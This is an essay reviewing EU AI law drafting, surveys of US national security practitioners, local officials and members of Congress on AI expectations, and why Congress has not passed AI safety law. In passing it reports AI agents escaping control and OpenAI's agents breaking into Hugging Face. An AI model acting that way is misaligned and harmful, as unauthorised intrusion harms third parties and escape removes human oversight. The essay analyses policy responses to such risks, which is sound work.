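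The slow procedure also let the EU find its mistake while the law was still a draft. The US Commerce Department could issue its first chip controls without such a process, but its mistake stayed in force for a year. A faster legislature might well have passed the 2021 version of the AI Act and had to start again after ChatGPT was released.

The dispute over escaped agents has a different cause. The December 2023 compromise text already listed offensive cyber capabilities and "unintended issues of control" among the risks of general-purpose models, so negotiators had foreseen roughly this kind of danger. They also kept the exemption for research and testing, which had appeared in an early form in Slovenia's 2021 text. They seem to have assumed a model would do little harm to outsiders before its release.

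## What US officials say they expect from AI

The US Congress has yet to pass any safety rules for the most capable AI models. Its members may expect little from AI, or they may expect a lot but be unable or unwilling to act. Four studies from 2022 to 2026 give some idea of what American officials think, but they cover different people, and only one included a question about dates.

### Practitioners who expect AGI by 2032

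*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Their median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median date for AI that far surpasses people in every domain was 2038, although 20 respondents thought that would never happen.

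The 2032 date is 18 years earlier than the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel that spring, partly because the definitions differ. The IST survey described AGI as having "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains", with no test and no limit on cost, while the panel's definition was much stricter. The same person could consistently expect AGI in 2032 by IST's definition and much later by the panel's.

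The choice of respondents probably matters as much. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and offered $150 for completing the survey. Of those who completed it, 87% had worked in the US government, some as under secretaries or generals. But 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs, and only 17% of those with government experience had worked in Congress. The survey is good evidence of what AI specialists in and around the national security agencies expect, but weak evidence of what other people there expect.

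Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that these dates are close to professional forecasters' predictions. They cite a model by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a much later date, so the agreement depends on which forecasters are used.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe, supported the survey. The foreword's most alarming claim is that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 25 put the chance of AI killing more than 10 million people by 2050 in a higher range than the maximum they thought society should accept, nine chose the same range for both,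 and 22 put the chance lower. The claimed majority is therefore 34 of those 56 people, out of 111 respondents in total. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), wrongly states that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. The 33% was the median probability respondents gave, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

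In the foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan write that the most important finding is a "gap between judgment and action". They think practitioners have judged the danger largely correctly, but their institutions haven't responded. Some answers fit this view. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents named the speed of response and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks.

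In their written answers, however, respondents mostly criticised other people's judgement. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said that their colleagues thought they had more time than they did. If they are right, a good part of the national security community expects too little from AI. But respondents were asked for the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, which invited criticism, and specialists in any subject tend to think their colleagues neglect it. A few respondents saw errors in both directions, with leaders overrating what AI can do soon and underrating how hard it is to build AI into military equipment.

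### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The oldest of the four studies has the best sample. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The polling organisation CivicPulse drew the samples at random from places with more than 1,000 residents. The results are dated, since even the second survey is more than three years old.

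When asked about the period from 2025 to 2050, 83% of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 62% expected more innovation in the US. On local jobs, 48% expected a decrease and 17% expected an increase. These answers show that most officials already thought AI would have large effects. They don't show whether the officials expected too little, because none of the questions covered how capable AI would become or when.

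| | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the effects officials expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050, and infer that ChatGPT didn't shift those expectations. That inference is a bit too strong, because each official saw only some of the questions, which made small changes hard to detect, and different people answered in each year. Officials' views of the longer term became much more negative, but that question was also part of an experiment, so the comparison is less reliable. The rise in support for regulation is the most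 reliable result.

In the two surveys combined, 57% of officials thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half didn't feel informed enough to make them. Only a small fraction of the country's roughly 39,000 local governments have since restricted data centers, so most of the 57% may have been right. But the officials who were wrong had to make decisions about data centers with little time to learn about them.

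### Reading every member of Congress with a language model

Local officials don't write federal law, and few of the IST respondents had worked in Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post, covers members of Congress. For a few hundred dollars, its author had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a risk to humanity, and how much they thought about AI in terms of competition with China.

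The post names 21 members of Congress, about 4%, as taking AGI seriously. They are ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent. Seven of the 21 talked only or mainly about losing a race to China. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

A member without quotes may have no opinion, may have kept it private, or may have said something that Claude missed. The scoring adds more noise. The author averaged GPT-4o's likely scores, so if 30 and 90 were equally likely, the member got 60, which matches neither reading. The author checked many of the quotes and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores.

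Even perfect scores would measure only public statements. A commenter who works in politics warned that these are different from beliefs and votes, since a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The list also isn't a count of the members who understand AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and chairs the House AI task force, is not on it. He may have doubted that AGI was near, or avoided the term.

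### Using AI and expecting things of it

The largest of the four studies has the least to do with what officials expect from AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Penta Group of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Of those surveyed, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, and about 60% used it every day, mostly for background research and drafting. Because the topic could be anything, the 27% figure doesn't show what officials think AI will do in the future.

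Daily use might still teach officials how fast AI is improving. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, report critics' view that politicians can't grasp the pace of change unless they use the technology. That headline seems to contradict Penta's figures, but both could be true if staff account for most of the use. However, McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices have chatbots such as ChatGPT but aren't authorized to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate. A senator's aide may therefore use AI every day but, like the free users Karpathy described, never see an agent do hours of work.

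### Alarm, and still no law

IST's survey closed on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit the industry, accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to slow down. Altman and Musk agreed within hours, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reports that by then, dozens of members of both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models.

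On November 19, three House members launched a caucus on AI safety with 26 colleagues, whose names appear in Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). Only five of the 29 were on the January list of members who took AGI seriously. Some of the other 24 had presumably changed their minds. The language models may have missed others, and a member can worry about rogue agents without expecting AGI. Joining the caucus also doesn't commit members to vote a particular way.

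Attitudes to China have also become more varied. The January post described both parties as fixated on the race. In September the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, asked President Trump to seek closer coordination with China on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting.

None of this has produced a law. House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the pre-election recess until the House had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but members left that week to campaign. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that in December, bills on subjects from copyright to emergency shutdown were still in committee. Any that don't pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

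If low expectations of AI had been the only obstacle to action in Congress, the summer's incidents should have largely removed it. But three months around an election is a short time to judge by, and Congress is slow on most subjects.

### Staff, authority and incentive

Lack of expertise is the explanation some members give themselves. Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, quotes Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who was asked whether Congress should act by the end of the year: "It's too complex a subject." Congress once had its own technology think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment, but closed it in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding it. (The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over some of the work.)

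More staff would help members judge AI bills, but Congress already has many that it has not passed. In September, ten House members from both parties told their leaders that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). In July, Trahan and Obernolte had introduced one of the more ambitious proposals, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to disclose risks, submit to independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents.

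The people who want these laws mostly lack the authority to pass them. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so it falls to many committees that rarely act together, according to eNCA. Party leaders then decide what reaches a vote. Whitesides said the new caucus was needed because most other House groups either educate members or write bills within their own party (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Agencies can't easily make these rules themselves. The Commerce Department could restrict chip exports in 2022 because Congress had given it broad export powers years earlier, but no comparable law covers the safety of frontier models.

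Voters give members of Congress some incentive to act. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most respondents want new regulations. But a Republican who supports a bill may have to oppose President Trump, who called the idea that AI threatens humanity a "HOAX". Obernolte thinks Trump was objecting to excessive regulation, not to all oversight.

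Johnson instead objects that if Congress rushes to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". That argument makes sense only if AI will be extremely important, so Johnson may expect as much from it as the people who want to restrain it. The same may be true of the seven members on the January list who cared mainly about China. Because high expectations can lead an official to favour speed as easily as caution, the absence of a law is poor evidence that Congress expects little from AI.

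Officials who follow AI closely already have high expectations of it, and limited authority and disagreement about aims explain the inaction better than ignorance does. This may not be true of Congress as a whole. These studies don't show what the 151 members without quotes expected, and a bill needs votes from many members who have never specialised in AI.

### Whether the industry's forecasts carry too much weight

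Officials' high expectations of AI may come from companies that benefit from those expectations. Prior quotes two Republicans with this suspicion. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, asked why executives who call for a slowdown don't stop work in their own companies. Brad Knott of North Carolina thought big firms might want regulation to suppress smaller competitors. Some IST respondents shared the concern, writing that officials who can't separate hype from technical reality come to rely on industry claims, and that companies define AGI in whatever way attracts investment.

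A reasonable answer to Downing's question is that a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so an executive can sincerely want a rule that binds all of them. Knott may be right about some proposals, but who gains from a rule doesn't affect whether the forecast behind it is correct. At least in mathematics and programming, company leaders have tended to expect progress sooner than it came, while most other forecasters have expected it later. An official who had added a year to the companies' forecasts since 2022 would probably have predicted progress in those two fields more accurately than one who ignored the forecasts.

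Forecasts with no connection to the industry are also hard to find. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project. He previously made forecasts at OpenAI and resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He has no obvious reason to promote OpenAI's products, but some of his knowledge comes from working there. Groups that want to restrict AI, including the Future of Life Institute, have interests of their own.

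Officials would rely less on other people's claims about AI models if the government tested the models itself. IST's respondents complained that it has no independent capacity to do this. That is somewhat exaggerated, because a small center in the Commerce Department already evaluates some models. In August the administration added a voluntary security review before release, but eNCA reports that its scope is unclear and that industry observers doubt it will have much effect. Better testing would show officials what models do today, but they would still need forecasts of what models will do in 2030, and most of the people who can forecast this well have worked for an AI company or hope to influence what one does.
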